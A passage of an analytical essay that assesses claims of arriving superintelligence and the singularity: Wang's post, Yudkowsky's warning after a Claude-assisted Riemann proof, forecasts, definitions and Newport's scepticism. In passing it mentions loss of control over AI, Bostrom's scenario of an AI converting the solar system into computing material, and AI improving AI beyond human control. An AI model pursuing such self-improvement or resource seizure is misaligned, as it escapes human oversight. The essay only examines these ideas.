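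This argument assumes that all tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that a machine that can do the hardest tasks can also do all the easier ones. Kelly's objection to ranking minds applies here. Treating a psychiatrist's most difficult patient isn't an easier version of proving a theorem about prime numbers, and a person who could prove the theorem might be unable to help the patient.

It is also doubtful that know-how can be separated from intelligence in this way. A bright recruit learns a company's know-how by watching, asking and making mistakes. If researchers have to supply it to a model field by field, the model lacks an ability to learn that many people, including Chollet, would consider part of intelligence. Wang could reply that the label doesn't matter if engineers can fill the gap. That may be true, but it makes his claim a forecast about engineering. The record since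 o3 is mixed. Models became far better at programming, but 18 months after o3 the best model in one test of office work still finished only about a fifth of the tasks.

Thought alone can't speed up experiments, as the earlier example of drug trials showed. The atomic bomb is another example. Wang wrote that it was "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. The physics may have been easier, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, largely because enriching uranium and making plutonium required huge factories. A project can be intellectually easier than a proof and still take far more time and money.

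Meta has a large stake in Wang being right. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the company expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion this year, mostly because of AI, and that Mark Zuckerberg promised investors in January "a big year for delivering personal superintelligence". Meta's models also trail those of its rivals, which would matter less if intelligence were no longer the bottleneck. But Wang also warned in the same post that people might lose control of AI, which doesn't obviously help Meta sell it.

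The rest of November's results don't settle whether the ability extends beyond mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several from the ten days around the Riemann proof, including a candidate framework for quantum gravity and proofs about the limits of certain kinds of computation. A 16-year-old using her own AI set-up on a laptop produced some of the smaller results. The list covers a wide range of mathematics and theoretical physics, but all of the work can be done with symbols. The physics proposals also need experiments to test whether they describe the world.

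### Yudkowsky's warning sign

The proof alarmed Eliezer Yudkowsky, but he did not say that superintelligence had arrived. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as calling the proof the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, a warning sign that people had named in advance over three decades.

It matters that people named the problem in advance, because that makes it harder to believe a sceptic who says developers tried many famous problems and announced the ones that happened to suit the machine. In December 2024, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. In Bostrom's 2014 book, as Understanding AI recalls, an AI asked to solve the same problem converts the solar system into computing material. Claude and Alpöge solved it without doing anything like that, so the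 problem did not require a machine as powerful as the one in Bostrom's story.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". His prediction is narrower than Wang's claim about nearly every field, and it could be true even if AI remained poor at planning weddings. But Yudkowsky thinks AI research is testable, so AI could become very good at improving AI.

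Parts of AI research are testable. An engineer can measure whether a new training method produces a better model with the same amount of computing. But each such test may tie up thousands of chips for weeks, whereas the proof checker Lean can reject a bad proof overnight, so an AI system would get far fewer attempts at improving training methods than at proving theorems. There is also no simple test of whether a research question is worth asking.

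Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. A bomb normally requires about 90 per cent, so the uranium isn't an immediate threat. But natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and enriching it to 15 per cent takes more than four-fifths of the work needed to reach 90. The comparison therefore holds only if most of the work of building a dangerous superintelligence is over. That is Yudkowsky's judgement, and the proof doesn't show it, because nobody has a formula for AI like the one physicists use to calculate the work of enriching uranium.

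The announcement surprised forecasters. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of a proof was in the 2040s as late as July, and 2035 a week before the announcement. Afterwards, the chance on a betting market that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. thezvi thinks traders overreacted. A surprise of this size is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, including forecasts that superintelligence is decades away, but it doesn't show what today's models can do outside mathematics.

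### Today's agents as weak superintelligence

By December 2025 some people were arguing online that weak superintelligence had already arrived and that only a shifting vocabulary concealed it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Around 2010 "AGI" meant a machine that could reason about a vast range of subjects, and "super" intelligence would naturally mean more intelligence than humans have.
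2. Current AI agents can discuss almost any subject, and they beat the average person on many tests, including IQ tests.
3. People deny that superintelligence has arrived only because they raise the standard whenever a machine reaches it.

The usual reply is that a term means what its users have meant by it, even if its parts suggest something else. The word "supernova", for example, doesn't mean a slightly brighter nova. Good and Bostrom both compared the machine with the best people, not the average person. A definition that counted anyone above average as superintelligent would include roughly half of humanity.

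The IQ scores are weak evidence in any case. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored above the human average on some IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number sequences, and could do nothing else. Current agents can clearly do much more, but we know this from their other abilities rather than from their IQ scores.

The complaint about rising standards is stronger when it concerns AGI, as Chen and his colleagues argued in *Nature*. Some tests once proposed for AGI, such as holding a conversation about a game of chess while playing it, look easy today. The well-known definitions of superintelligence have always been demanding, so there was no low standard to abandon.

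The meaning of "superintelligence" can change, and the US government is trying to change it. If enough people called today's agents superintelligent, that would eventually become correct English. But it would not make older predictions, such as Good's intelligence explosion, apply to those agents, because the predictions were about systems that met a higher standard.

In July 2026 Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's mission alignment team, said that "superhuman intelligence is here". He did not name a task or a group of people for comparison, so he may have meant that AI now does mental work no person can do, as in Smith's argument, or that it is more intelligent than people generally, which would fit the complaint about standards. He may also have meant only that AI is superhuman at some things, which hardly anyone denies. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said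 at an NDTV conference in October that some models were already superhuman in specific fields, but he still put superintelligence a year to 18 months away.

### "Has arrived", "is arriving" and the singularity

Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", but not all readers noticed the tense. Giella took him to mean that it would arrive soon. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* presented his argument as showing the "definitive arrival" of superintelligence. After the post caused an outcry, Wang explained that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by several months. His explanation supports Giella's more cautious reading, because he couldn't sensibly have said this about something that had already happened.

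If superintelligence has already arrived, somebody should be able to identify the system and test it now. The claim that it is still arriving rests on a trend, and could turn out to be wrong if progress slows or people stop it.

In his post, Musk also welcomed readers to the singularity, which is a different claim. "Superintelligence" refers to how able a system is, while "the singularity" refers to a period of change, usually one in which AI improves itself so fast that people can't keep up. Either might occur without the other. A company could build a superintelligence and forbid it to do AI research, while a narrow system that only designed AI could set off runaway improvement.

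A singularity in the strict sense requires each doubling of AI's ability to make the next one quicker. If ability doubled every four months, growth would be steep but predictable, and it would never become infinite. But if the first doubling took 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months. Real systems would reach limits on chips and electricity long before that. Sceptics and believers can still measure whether the doubling time keeps shrinking.

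Demis Hassabis spoke in May 2026 of standing in the "foothills" of the singularity. Musk later said it had begun, and Altman said the same a few weeks after him, in August. The Week quotes several replies. The technology executive Robert Szczerba accepted Altman's idea of a "gentler" singularity, in which AI steadily changes work and research, but saw no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. That kind of singularity is hard to distinguish from ordinary technical progress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed such talk as "made up", although his company sells AI chips and might be expected to welcome it.

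Bostrom said AI was showing the "first stirrings" of self-improvement. He also compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which a traveller can cross without noticing anything unusual. If he is right, normal daily life isn't evidence for or against Altman's claim, because life would feel normal whether or not the singularity had begun.

VentureBeat's verdict after the Riemann proof shows how easily these claims are confused with one another. It decided that this was not yet a "post-human Singularity", because people still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and have to make sense of the results, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed". Its reasons for saying the Singularity hasn't arrived are specific enough to check, but it didn't say which threshold had been crossed.

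### Newport's claim that nobody knows how to build it

The computer scientist Cal Newport disagrees. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (10 September 2026), he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. "We have no idea how to create such machines," he writes, and he says we don't know whether they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are many key innovations away, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough.

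Newport published this ten weeks before the Riemann proof, which makes superintelligence look closer. Tao had said in October that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI", and 35 days later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the news also astonished people who were not committed sceptics like Marcus. If well-informed people were this wrong about how much innovation one very hard problem would take, Newport's confidence that superintelligence needs many more innovations deserves less trust too. He may still be right, because Claude had an expert guide and proofs might require none of the innovations that other kinds of work will need.

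His claim that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence holds up better against the results of 2026. No laboratory has published a method that would reliably produce one, and a proof about prime numbers doesn't provide one. But engineers sometimes build things before they understand them. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics, and the researchers who trained the first large language models couldn't explain why the models became so capable, and largely still can't. So not knowing how to build a superintelligence doesn't mean the companies won't build one.

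Newport says the companies expect their models to find the missing innovations for them, which he calls a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't count against it, though. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads, published a week after his essay, suggests that models are taking on more of this work. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested still fell short at open-ended research.
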